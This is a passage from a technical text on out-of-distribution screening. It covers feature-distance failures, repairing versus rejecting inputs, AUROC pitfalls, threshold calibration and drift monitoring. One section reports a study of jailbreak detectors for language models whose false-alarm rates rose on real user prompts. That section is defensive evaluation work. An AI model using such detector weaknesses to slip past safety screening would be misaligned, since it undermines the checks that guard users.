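A realistic repair can be worse than an obvious gap. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) used the image generator gpt-image-1 to remove labels and markings outside the hand from 200 X-rays of children's hands. They instructed it to preserve all anatomical details, but it could change any part of the image. They made three edited versions of each X-ray and ran networks that estimate the child's bone age and sex.

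The networks had worked well on the original X-rays, labels included. After the edits, the average error in bone age rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months. The generator had made the bones look more mature, for example by closing growth plates, the gaps near the ends of bones that disappear when a child stops growing. Even after a straight-line fit corrected the estimates, the average error was 19.6 months. The AUROC for telling girls from boys fell from 0.96 to 0.70, and the network labelled 85 of the 100 girls as boys, up from 12. The edited X-rays looked realistic, so a doctor would have had no obvious reason to distrust them.

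A mask that protects the hand would have prevented this failure, but it would not help if a label covered the growth plate itself. The generator would then have to fill in either an open or a closed plate, and the network would estimate the age from the generated plate.

Repair is more reliable when the replacement comes from another measurement of the same thing. *Attention-Based Preprocessing Framework for Improving Rare Transient Classification* (2025) repairs telescope images this way. It compares a bad image with a good exposure of the same patch of sky, finds the parts that differ, matches the brightness of the two images and copies over the good pixels. If the sky changed between the exposures, this can erase the short-lived events astronomers are looking for.

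### Choosing between rejecting and repairing

Whether to repair flagged inputs depends on how often repair helps, how often it harms and how many of the flagged inputs are corrupted. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the screen flagged 600 corrupted inputs, of which the classifier got 50% right, and 450 clean ones, of which it got 90% right. Suppose repair raises accuracy to 75% on the corrupted inputs and lowers it to 80% on the clean ones. The classifier is then right on 810 of the 1,050 flagged inputs instead of 705, and on 8,705 of all 10,000 instead of 8,600.

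If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs were corrupted, the screen would flag 60 corrupted inputs and 495 clean ones. Repair raises accuracy by 25 points on the corrupted inputs and lowers it by 10 on the clean ones, so it would gain 15 right answers and lose about 50. At these rates, repair increases the number of right answers only if more than 10 / (10 + 25) = 29% of the alarms are real. A gate that leaves most clean inputs alone lowers this threshold.

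Repair also changes when rejection is worthwhile. In the first example, 23% of the answers on flagged inputs are wrong after repair, compared with 33% before. By Chow's rule, rejecting all the flagged inputs is now worthwhile only if a rejection is less than 23% as bad as an error.

When inputs contain many separate measurements, rejecting every input with a bad value can leave many of them unanswered. If each of 15 sensors independently has a 5% chance of a fault, this policy rejects 54% of inputs. Replacing or ignoring one or two of the 15 values is then usually better. Rejection is better when a new measurement is easy to take, or when the damage covers the evidence the answer depends on. It is also better for inputs from new classes, because filling in their values from clean data makes them look more like a class the classifier knows.

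Running the screen again on the repaired input is a poor check, because values taken from clean data will look normal whether or not they are correct. A more useful test is to hide parts of clean, labelled inputs, repair them and count how often the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong. If the repair method involves chance, the operator can also repair the same input several times and reject it if the answers disagree. Among the edited X-rays, the predicted sex of the child differed between the three versions for 29.5% of patients. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since the bone-age estimates for the three versions of an X-ray typically differed by about 9 months but were on average 28 months too high.

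## Which corruptions feature distances miss, and how to test for them

An operator can reject or repair an input only if the screen flags it. If the screen misses a damaged photograph, the classifier labels it as usual. Calibration uses only clean inputs, so it can't reveal these misses. The engineer has to run damaged and unfamiliar inputs through the screen before anyone relies on it. Studies of where feature distances fail help the engineer choose those inputs.

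### Features that do not register the difference

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three classes from CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. No distance or threshold applied to the features can recover a difference that was present in the pixels but that the network discarded.

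Li and colleagues estimated how well any feature-based score could do by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates clean images from bad ones, on labelled features of both. They tested it on held-out images with four ImageNet networks and three sets of bad images, including ImageNet-OOD. The oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets from clean images, even though it was trained on labelled examples of bad images that a real screen would never have. They treat one minus its AUROC as error that no feature-based method can remove.

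A linear classifier trained on clean and damaged features gives only an approximate limit on what a feature distance can detect. Its boundary is flat, so it can't separate damage that scatters features in every direction around the clean data, which a distance would catch easily. The classifier is still useful for diagnosing why the screen misses a batch of damaged images. If it can't separate new examples either, the engineer probably needs features from another layer or another network. If it can, the features contain the necessary information, but the distance gives it too little weight.

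### Features confined to a few class directions

A network loses the most information when its training images all look alike in ways unrelated to their classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite photographs or pictures of food. The tissue slides all share the same microscope and staining, so features that record these do not help to tell one tissue from another. Training therefore does nothing to preserve these features, and common techniques that shrink unneeded weights tend to remove them.

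What remains lies mostly in the directions that separate the classes. The means of C classes can differ in at most C − 1 directions, so a network with 2,048 features and six classes may use only about five. Yang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank,

r = exp(−sum of v_j ln v_j)

where v_j is the share of the total variance that lies in direction j. If the variance is spread evenly over five directions, r is 5. A ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2. In six of the eight collections the effective rank was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary a lot within each class.

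They then measured what share of clean images a Mahalanobis screen wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution images. When those were a different kind of image, such as house numbers shown to a tissue classifier, the screen flagged an average of 25.6% of clean images. When they came from classes held out from the same collection, the average was 70.1%, which would make the screen useless.

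Their theoretical argument assumes that foreign images, like clean ones, have almost no variation outside the class directions. The constant that engineers add to each variance then limits how much the Mahalanobis score can amplify the little variation that remains. But in 38 of their 40 comparisons, foreign images had more feature energy outside the class directions than clean images did, so some signal survives. This may be why the Mahalanobis score did much better on foreign images than softmax confidence, which had to flag 51.3% of clean images to catch 95% of foreign ones.

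DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied collection, had the opposite weakness. With a Mahalanobis score on its features, catching 95% of the foreign images meant flagging only 1.1% of clean images, but catching 95% of the held-out classes meant flagging 81.2% of them. Yang and colleagues combined the two networks by training the classifier to predict, as an extra task, the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This lowered the false-alarm rate from 25.6% to 13.9% for foreign images and from 70.1% to 59.1% for held-out classes, with little effect on classification accuracy in most collections. Contrastive training, which had helped on the varied images of CIFAR-10, made the Mahalanobis score worse in both tests here.

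An operator who can't retrain the classifier could run a second screen on DINOv2's features to catch foreign images. That would use extra computation and part of the false-alarm allowance, and it would leave the held-out classes almost as hard to detect as before.

### Differences lost among irrelevant features

Even when damage changes the features, random variation in other directions can hide the change. Suppose clean inputs vary independently in 512 directions, each with variance 1, and a fault shifts one of them by three standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean input has mean 512 and standard deviation 32, and the fault adds only 9 on average. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the screen catches about 9% of the faulty inputs, while a score that used only the affected direction would catch 85%.

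Li and colleagues measured how much this hurts detection on the same four ImageNet networks. For each set of bad images, they found the directions in which clean and bad features together varied most, then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

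An operator can't count on that gain, because choosing the directions required examples of the bad images. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection clearly worse on photographs of textures and nature. Tuning a screen to catch one kind of bad input can therefore make it worse at catching another, and a test that includes only the first kind will show an improvement. The relative Mahalanobis score is also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but it estimates them from clean data alone, which can't show which directions a future fault will affect.

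### Ink in the wrong colour

Anthony and colleagues found that red ink on a reddish mole was easier to detect than black ink, the reverse of what one would expect. In their skin photographs, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. They named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes by players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. In their account, a screen is better at detecting foreign objects that resemble what the network was trained to look at.

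One study labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the ink or colour chart in them, then tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. The table gives AUROCs for three scores on the skin photographs. Red, orange and yellow charts count as similar in colour to a skin lesion.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
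| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

The effect is large for ink but small for charts, which the distances detect easily in any colour. Across the skin photographs, the average drop from similar to dissimilar colours was 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods based on the classifier's output. Softmax confidence detected ink in other colours better than the Mahalanobis score did, but was much worse on the charts.

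Only 22 images in the ink result contained red ink and no other colour, but two further experiments support it. When Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts without changing their shape or texture, charts in the colour of a lesion were still easier to detect than black ones. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

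Detection also depends on the choice of layer. In some layers of the skin network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues' results in the table come from the best layer for each kind of object. An operator can't identify that layer without examples of the object, so detection in practice is likely to be worse.

#### Why the colour matters

Their explanation is that colour differences lie mostly in directions where clean images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, so it gives those directions little weight. In one layer of the skin network, directions with more variance did tend to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47).

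Dividing by the variance can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour distance doesn't do this, yet its AUROC fell by 16 points between red and other ink, slightly more than the Mahalanobis score's 13. It also could explain why a big difference in colour adds little to the distance, but not why a small one should add more.

Anthony and colleagues still got a partial remedy from it. They found the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar charts and removed them from every feature vector:

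z′ = (I − UUᵀ)z

Here the columns of U are the five directions and I is the identity matrix. They chose the directions using the charts and then tested on ink, so the remedy carried over from one kind of object to another. It narrowed the gap between colours for several feature-based methods, but not all, and it requires a collection of foreign objects labelled by colour.

Slight random variation in the colours of the training images raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86 for red ink and from 0.64 to 0.71 for other ink, while lowering the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Red ink was still easier to detect. Stronger variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence for red ink from 0.70 to 0.58.

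### Damage that makes an input look more normal

A score can do worse than chance on one kind of damage while working for others. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested screens on recordings of brain activity from 19 scalp electrodes. They damaged clean recordings with accidental errors that occur in clinics, such as a wrong sampling rate, swapped electrodes or the wrong filter, in steps of increasing severity. The table gives AUROCs at the mildest and most severe steps for a network that classifies recordings as normal or abnormal.

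| Damage | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.548 to 0.654 | 0.517 to 0.383 | 0.947 to 0.989 |
| Swapped electrodes | 0.583 to 0.775 | 0.549 to 0.526 | 0.754 to 0.942 |
| Fast activity removed | 0.500 to 0.541 | 0.499 to 0.511 | 0.822 to 0.990 |
| Slow activity removed | 0.348 to 0.285 | 0.514 to 0.446 | 0.604 to 0.872 |

When a filter removed slow brain activity, the damaged recordings had smaller Mahalanobis distances than clean ones, and more severe damage made the problem worse. On a second collection, the AUROC fell from 0.263 to 0.153. At 0.153, a badly filtered recording has about an 85% chance of looking more normal than a clean one. Bomatter and Gouk don't explain the reversal. The filter removes part of the signal, so it may shrink the features and move them towards the centre of the clean data, as can happen with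 a blank image.

The last column shows that the damage can be detected from the recordings themselves. Signal in the Noise, a method the same researchers helped develop, does not use the classifier. It trains a separate model to turn random noise into realistic recordings, runs that model backwards on each new input, and checks whether the result looks like random noise.

Reversing the sign of the Mahalanobis score would fix the filter problem but ruin detection of swapped electrodes. A screen can instead flag both unusually low and unusually high scores. The study illustrates this with another score, the likelihood of a recording under the separate model. Recordings without fast activity are smooth, and the model assigned them higher likelihoods than clean ones, so likelihood had an AUROC of 0.016. Typicality, which measures how far the likelihood is from its clean average in either direction,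 had an AUROC of 0.975 on the same recordings. When slow activity was missing, typicality raised the AUROC only from 0.367 to 0.546. A two-sided screen also has to divide its false alarms between the two ends, so it misses some high-scoring inputs that a one-sided screen would catch at the same overall false alarm rate.

Scores based on a network's outputs can also reverse when engineers apply them to a new task. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, trained networks to predict survival from CT scans of head and neck cancer patients, then tested them on scans taken with other scanner settings. The energy score, which combines all of a network's pre-softmax outputs, averaged an AUROC of 0.41 for overall survival. Familiar images usually produce large outputs in a classifier, but these networks' outputs describe risk over time, and they tended to be more negative for familiar scans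 than for unfamiliar ones.

Zhao and colleagues propose a score that adds up how far a patient's predicted risk is above the average in the training data. It did better, averaging an AUROC of 0.59 for overall survival. But below-average risk lowers it, so the score ranks patients by their predicted risk. Its false alarms would fall mainly on the patients with the worst outlook.

How easily a screen detects a change is also a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Zhao and colleagues measured harm by how often the network correctly predicted which of two patients would have the event first. For the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body, a longer exposure time reduced this rate from 89% to 59%. For overall survival, thicker image slices left it at 66%. Over 16 combinations of outcome and scanner setting, the correlation between this loss and the AUROC of their own score was only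 0.26, so an engineer has to measure harm and detection separately.

### A test before deployment

These failures suggest a set of inputs that every screen should be tested on. After freezing the classifier, features, score and threshold, the engineer damages copies of clean labelled inputs that were not used for fitting or calibration. The copies keep their correct labels, so the same test can measure both detection and classification accuracy.

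| Test inputs | Variations | Failure they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copies | Noise, blur, low contrast and sensor faults, each at three or more strengths | Damage that leaves the score unchanged or lowers it |
| Blank images | Black, white and single colours; half of the image missing | Small feature vectors that pass as typical |
| Foreign objects | The same ink mark, ruler or label in several colours and sizes | Changes in high-variance directions |
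| Misplaced values | Frozen or delayed readings, swapped channels | Values that are normal individually but wrong together |
| Nearby new classes | Objects or diagnoses that resemble the known classes | Differences that the network never learned |

The test should include damage that removes information, such as blur and filtering, and damage that adds something, such as noise. It needs several strengths of damage because a screen may catch only damage that anyone would notice, and because a score that falls as the damage gets worse clearly indicates a reversal. To test for foreign objects, the engineer can paste one mark onto many images and change only its colour, as Anthony and colleagues did with the charts.

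New classes are harder to produce. Yang and colleagues trained each network on about two thirds of the classes in a collection and used the rest as new ones. An operator who does this needs a second network, which may behave differently from the one they will use. Collecting images of neighbouring classes avoids this problem, but someone must check the images for known classes, as was done for ImageNet-OOD.

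Each combination of damage type and strength needs enough test images. If a screen catches 18 of 22 images with red ink, its true detection rate could be from about 60% to 95%. With 100 images and a measured rate of 80%, the uncertainty is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Ten damaged copies of one photograph provide less information than damaged copies of ten different photographs, because they share whatever makes damage to that photograph easy or hard to detect.

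The engineer should also keep some kinds of damage out of development. Li and colleagues' result on directions shows that a choice can help with one set of images and hurt with another, so only damage that was not used to choose the layer, score or threshold gives a fair estimate of how well the screen will catch unforeseen faults. Good results on accidental damage do not carry over to inputs deliberately designed to pass the screen.

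#### What to report for each kind of damage

For each combination, the report should give the detection rate at the chosen threshold and the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that pass the screen. The hypothetical results below are for 1,000 images of each kind. Within each row, the screen is equally likely to flag images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong.

| Input | Accuracy without a screen | Flagged | Passed | Wrong answers passed |
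|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 5% | 950 | 95 |
| Slight blur | 88% | 10% | 900 | 108 |
| Heavy blur | 60% | 85% | 150 | 60 |
| Purple ink | 70% | 25% | 750 | 225 |

Purple ink is a more urgent problem than slight blur, although the screen detects slight blur least well and the engineer would have picked it from detection rates alone. Three quarters of the inked photographs pass the screen, and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong. It is nearly as accurate on slightly blurred images as on clean ones, so catching more of them would mostly mean rejecting images it classifies correctly.

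Bomatter and Gouk reported both measures for their brain recordings. Their classifier was right on 80.5% of clean recordings but only 67.5% of an equal mixture of clean recordings and copies with the wrong sampling rate. This implies that it was right on about 54.5% of the copies; guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for the mixture after three kinds of screening.

| Screen | Coverage | Accepted accuracy |
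|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Signal in the Noise | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Signal in the Noise rejected almost all the copies and restored accuracy to its level on clean recordings. On clean recordings alone, it flagged 1.5% instead of the intended 1%. Softmax confidence rejected about a tenth of the mixture with little benefit. On clean recordings alone, it raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, so a test using only those recordings would have made it look like the better screen.

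If the screen misses one kind of damage, adding a separate check may be simpler than designing a new score. For example, a program can detect a blank image by measuring how much its pixels vary. Each extra check adds false alarms, so the engineer has to recalibrate the whole system and repeat the test.

### Why AUROC can favour the wrong screen

Most of the results above are AUROCs, which are useful for finding reversals and gross failures but not for choosing between two working screens. Suppose screen A is the invented screen for inked photographs, whose scores have mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for clean images, and mean 13 and standard deviation 2 for inked ones. Screen B scores clean images the same way, but its scores for inked images have mean 12 and standard deviation 1.

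| Measure | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 75% | 64% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 63% | 37% |
| Detection at 0.1% false alarms | 48% | 14% |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 61% | 36% |

Screen B has the higher AUROC but is worse at every threshold an operator would be likely to use. Its scores for inked images cluster just above its scores for clean ones, so a strict threshold misses most of the inked images. Screen A gives some inked images very high scores and scores others within the clean range. False-alarm rates below 5% can contribute at most 0.05 to the AUROC, so B's advantage at higher rates outweighs A's advantage below 5%.

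In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund simulated three screens with the same AUROC, 0.847. At 95% detection, their false-alarm rates ranged from 46% to 63%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their miss rates ranged from 46% to 80%. The screen with the fewest false alarms at 95% detection had the most misses at a 5% false-alarm rate, so even two measures at fixed thresholds can rank screens in opposite orders.

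Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object to setting a separate threshold for each set of bad images, as researchers do when they report false alarms at 95% detection. An operator has only one threshold and doesn't know which kind of bad input will come next. They recommend using the same threshold for every test set and choosing it without looking at any of them. A conformal threshold meets this condition because it depends only on clean inputs.

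Screens can also use different rules for setting the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight screens on a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to land a simulated spacecraft. The screen with the highest average AUROC, 0.87, predicts the craft's next state from its current state and the engine command, and measures the error. Its threshold is the highest score on held-out clean data. Most of the others use a high percentile of the clean scores, which raises more false alarms but catches more faults. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the screen with the highest AUROC may not catch the most faults in use.

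The same benchmark shows how an AUROC can be high for the wrong reason. Mittag and colleagues introduced each fault a third of the way through the longest possible flight, so clean readings came early in the flight and faulty ones late. One screen, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, did well when they compared early readings with late ones. Its average AUROC was only 0.54 when they compared faulty readings with clean ones from the same moment of other flights, so it had mostly been separating early readings from late ones. A similar mistake with photographs is to compare clean images from one clinic with damaged images from another. Comparing clean images with damaged copies of the same images avoids this problem.

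Averaging over many faults also hides the ones that screens detect poorly. The best AUROC from any screen was 0.999 for random noise but 0.70 for sensor readings that arrived several steps late, because each late reading was normal in itself. It was 0.64 for a fault that changed the craft's motion only while the main engine fired.

### How many clean inputs confirm a low false-alarm rate

Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many fresh clean inputs. An engineer whose screen flags none of n independent clean inputs can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below f only if (1 − f)ⁿ is at most 5%. That takes 59 inputs for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The number needed is roughly 3 / f.

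A screen with a true rate just below 1% will rarely pass such a test. At 0.9%, for example, the chance of no alarms in 299 inputs is 7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the engineer has to aim for a lower true rate and use a larger test that allows a few alarms. The table shows how a screen with a true rate of 0.5% would do.

| Clean test inputs | Most alarms allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
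| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

Aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 1% would lower screen A's detection rate from 63% to 58%. An operator who doesn't need proof that the rate stays within 1% can keep the 1% target and rely on the conformal guarantee. They can then use a smaller test on clean inputs only to look for serious mistakes, such as reused training data.

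As in calibration, the inputs must be independent. With 150 spare clean photographs of different moles, a clinic could at best show that the screen's false-alarm rate is below 2%, and only if the screen flagged none of them. That result would hold only while new clean photographs resembled the ones in the test.

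## Keeping the false-alarm rate steady in use

A conformal threshold keeps false alarms at the chosen rate only while new clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs. At a skin clinic, a new camera, younger patients, or more tanned patients in summer can break that condition. The new photographs may all be undamaged, and they count as clean despite the changed source because the clinic wants answers for them. The screen keeps flagging whatever scores above the old threshold, and the operator isn't told that the false-alarm rate has changed.

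### How far a small shift moves the rate

If clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 5% of them, a new camera that raises the average score by half a standard deviation raises the false-alarm rate to 12.6%. A shift of a full standard deviation raises it to 26%. The proportional increase is larger for thresholds that initially flag fewer clean inputs.

| Change in clean scores | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% |
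|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Average up by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Average up by a full standard deviation | 26.0% | 9.2% |
| Same average, standard deviation 1.5 times as large | 13.6% | 6.0% |
| Average down by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The last row has fewer false alarms, but the screen may also miss more damage, because the change that lowers clean scores may lower the scores of damaged inputs too. If the scores of the invented screen's inked photographs fall by the same amount, detection at the 5% threshold falls from 75% to 67%.

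A larger calibration set doesn't help when inputs change, because it only estimates the false-alarm rate on the old inputs more precisely. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) states that, for a detector that screens user traffic, drift in legitimate users' behaviour changes the actual false-alarm rate at every threshold, whatever the calibration method.

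### Thresholds that did not carry over

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to break its rules. Four of the detectors use the model's internal activations or gradients, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had typed, 500 each from ToxicChat and WildChat.

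The table gives false-alarm rates on ToxicChat for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples.

| Language model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% |

On WildChat, the thresholds set on Dolly gave false-alarm rates above 5% for 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, a rate of 7% or 8% could be due to chance, but a rate above 9% rarely would be, and most pairs exceeded 9% on ToxicChat. Tehabsim and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. MTK did better when they calibrated it on equally few ToxicChat prompts, so the small calibration set was not the cause, and removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.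 Dolly prompts score lower than what people type into a chatbot. Some of MTK's harmless reference examples also came from Dolly, which helps to explain the low scores.

Even simple changes to an image can raise the false-alarm rate. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a screen that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. In one of its experiments, a threshold set to flag 5% of cropped images flagged 26.6% of mirrored ones. A 5% threshold calibrated on all three variations in the test (cropping, mirroring and noise) flagged between 4.3% and 5.6% of each. (The experiment compared each altered image with its original, which a working screen couldn't do.) An engineer who knows what ordinary variation to expect can therefore prevent some false alarms by including it in the calibration set from the start.

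Thresholds that limit misses have the same weakness. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) set thresholds for software that outlines organs in CT scans, and these limited misses as intended on other scans from the same collection. On a second collection, only three of the 12 organs had a usable threshold that kept the miss rate within 10%.

### Monitoring the alarm count

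Without labels, an operator can't measure the false-alarm rate directly but can count alarms. A screen with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 100 alarms on average in 10,000 independent clean inputs, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Counts between 80 and 120 are unremarkable, but a count of 150 almost certainly means that the false-alarm rate isn't 1% or that the inputs aren't all clean and independent.

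An unexpected number of false alarms may come from the threshold itself. When the threshold is set from 999 calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, or 31 alarms per 10,000 inputs. Combined with the random variation in the count, this gives a standard deviation of about 33 alarms instead of 10.

Because the threshold stays fixed, the operator can replace the theoretical 100 with the average count from the first weeks of use, after checking a sample of those inputs by hand. This baseline also includes the usual number of real detections. If 0.5% of inputs are inked and the screen catches 63% of them, they add about 31 alarms per 10,000 inputs. As in calibration, several photographs of one mole should count as one unit. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*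 (2026) gives the same advice for factory images from one batch or specimen.

A small rise may stay within the normal range every day and still add up. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, use the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control, to find such changes. Each day's value x_i updates a running total:

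S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal average and k is an allowance, often half a standard deviation. The method signals a change when the total passes a limit h, commonly four standard deviations. A second total tracks decreases in the same way.

Suppose the normal count is 100 a day with a standard deviation of 10, so k = 5 and h = 40. If the average rises to 120, the total grows by about 15 a day and passes 40 on about the third day. A rule that signals only when one day's count exceeds 130 would take about six days. If the counts are normally distributed and their average stays at 100, the two totals together give a false signal about once in 170 days. Raising h to 50 reduces that to about once in 465 days and delays detection of the rise by less than a day.

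Zamzmi and colleagues applied the method to the daily average of a feature distance instead of the alarm count. In simulated streams, it detected a switch from chest X-rays to other kinds of image immediately, a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day, and a change in the orientation of CT slices within a few days.

Both the daily average score and the alarm count are worth tracking because they respond to different changes. Suppose the system screens 10,000 photographs a day and clean scores have a standard deviation of 1. If every clean score rises by 0.1, the average moves by 10 standard errors, while the alarm count at a 1% threshold rises from 100 to 130, or three standard deviations. If instead 1% of the photographs have ink on them, the average moves by only three standard errors, but the count rises to 162, or about six standard deviations.

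### More corruption or changed clean inputs

Comparing the average score with the alarm count gives only a hint of the cause, because slight damage to every photograph, such as dust on the lens, can also move all the scores a little. The alarm count alone is even weaker evidence. Ink on 1% of photographs gives 162 alarms, but so does a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in clean scores with no ink. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* points out that a large Mahalanobis distance may reflect damage, natural drift or a new operating condition.

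A reviewer can tell whether the false-alarm rate has changed by labeling a sample of the flagged photographs. Suppose the reviewer examines 100 of the 162. If 39 have ink on them, about 99 of the 162 alarms are false. That is 1.0% of the roughly 9,900 clean photographs, so the rate has not changed. If none of the 100 has any damage, the rate has risen to about 1.6%.

The reviewer should also label a random sample of the photographs that passed, to check whether the screen is missing more damaged ones than before. This takes more work when corruption is rare. Finding no damage in a sample of 500 shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of all passed photographs are damaged. In this example that could still be 59 photographs, nearly as many as the screen caught.

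Reviewers need a rule for what counts as clean, but Anthony and colleagues note that there is no agreed boundary between harmless changes and damage that makes the task impossible. For a new camera, the practical test is whether the classifier is still accurate on the new photographs. If accuracy has dropped, the extra alarms are useful, and raising the threshold to silence them would let more wrong answers through.

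### Recalibrating on recent data

If the new photographs are sound and the classifier handles them well, the simplest remedy is to compute a new threshold from them. This worked for MTK, and *A Few Large Shifts* reports the same for images. The table shows the share of altered CIFAR-10 images that the paper's screen flagged, first with a 5% threshold computed from unaltered images and then with a new threshold for each kind of change.

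| Change to the images | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The paper counts all of these images as harmless, so it treats the new thresholds as a success. An operator who wants to catch damaged images would see the last row as a failure, because the original threshold flagged 79% of pixelated images and the recalibrated one flags only 5%.

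The same thing happens on a smaller scale when damaged inputs get into the recent data. Suppose the operator of the invented screen resets the threshold every month so that it flags 1% of that month's photographs. If none of those photographs have ink on them, the screen detects 63% of inked photographs. If 2% have ink, the new threshold is higher and detection falls to 46%. If 10% have ink, detection falls to 10%. The alarm rate stays at 1% throughout, so a lens that slowly gets dirtier would never show up in the monitoring.

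To avoid this, the operator should check the recent inputs by hand before recalibrating, or at least the highest-scoring ones, as Bashari and colleagues did. It also helps to keep the original calibration set and note how far each new threshold has moved from the first. After a series of small increases, the operator should inspect the camera.

The operator can use labels collected during monitoring as the new calibration set, but has to correct for how the photographs were chosen. Suppose reviewers label every flagged photograph and a fifth of the rest. If 162 of 10,000 clean photographs are flagged, the reviewers label those 162 and about 1,970 of the others. A threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% of these 2,130 photographs flags 21 of them. It also flags only 21 of the full 10,000, so the new false-alarm rate would be 0.2% instead of 1%. Counting each labeled photograph that passed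 five times removes the error.

With a new threshold, the score still measures distance from the old reference data. If the inputs have changed a lot, the engineer may have to refit the means and covariance on part of the new data and calibrate the threshold on the rest.

### Weighting the calibration data

If the mix of inputs has changed but each kind already appears in the calibration set, the operator can keep the set and give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. The weighted p-value is

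p(x) = (w(x) + sum of w_i over calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (w(x) + sum of all w_i)

where the weight w says how many times more common an input like this is in recent data than in the calibration data. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives an input a 75% chance of being recent, and the two sets are the same size, the weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

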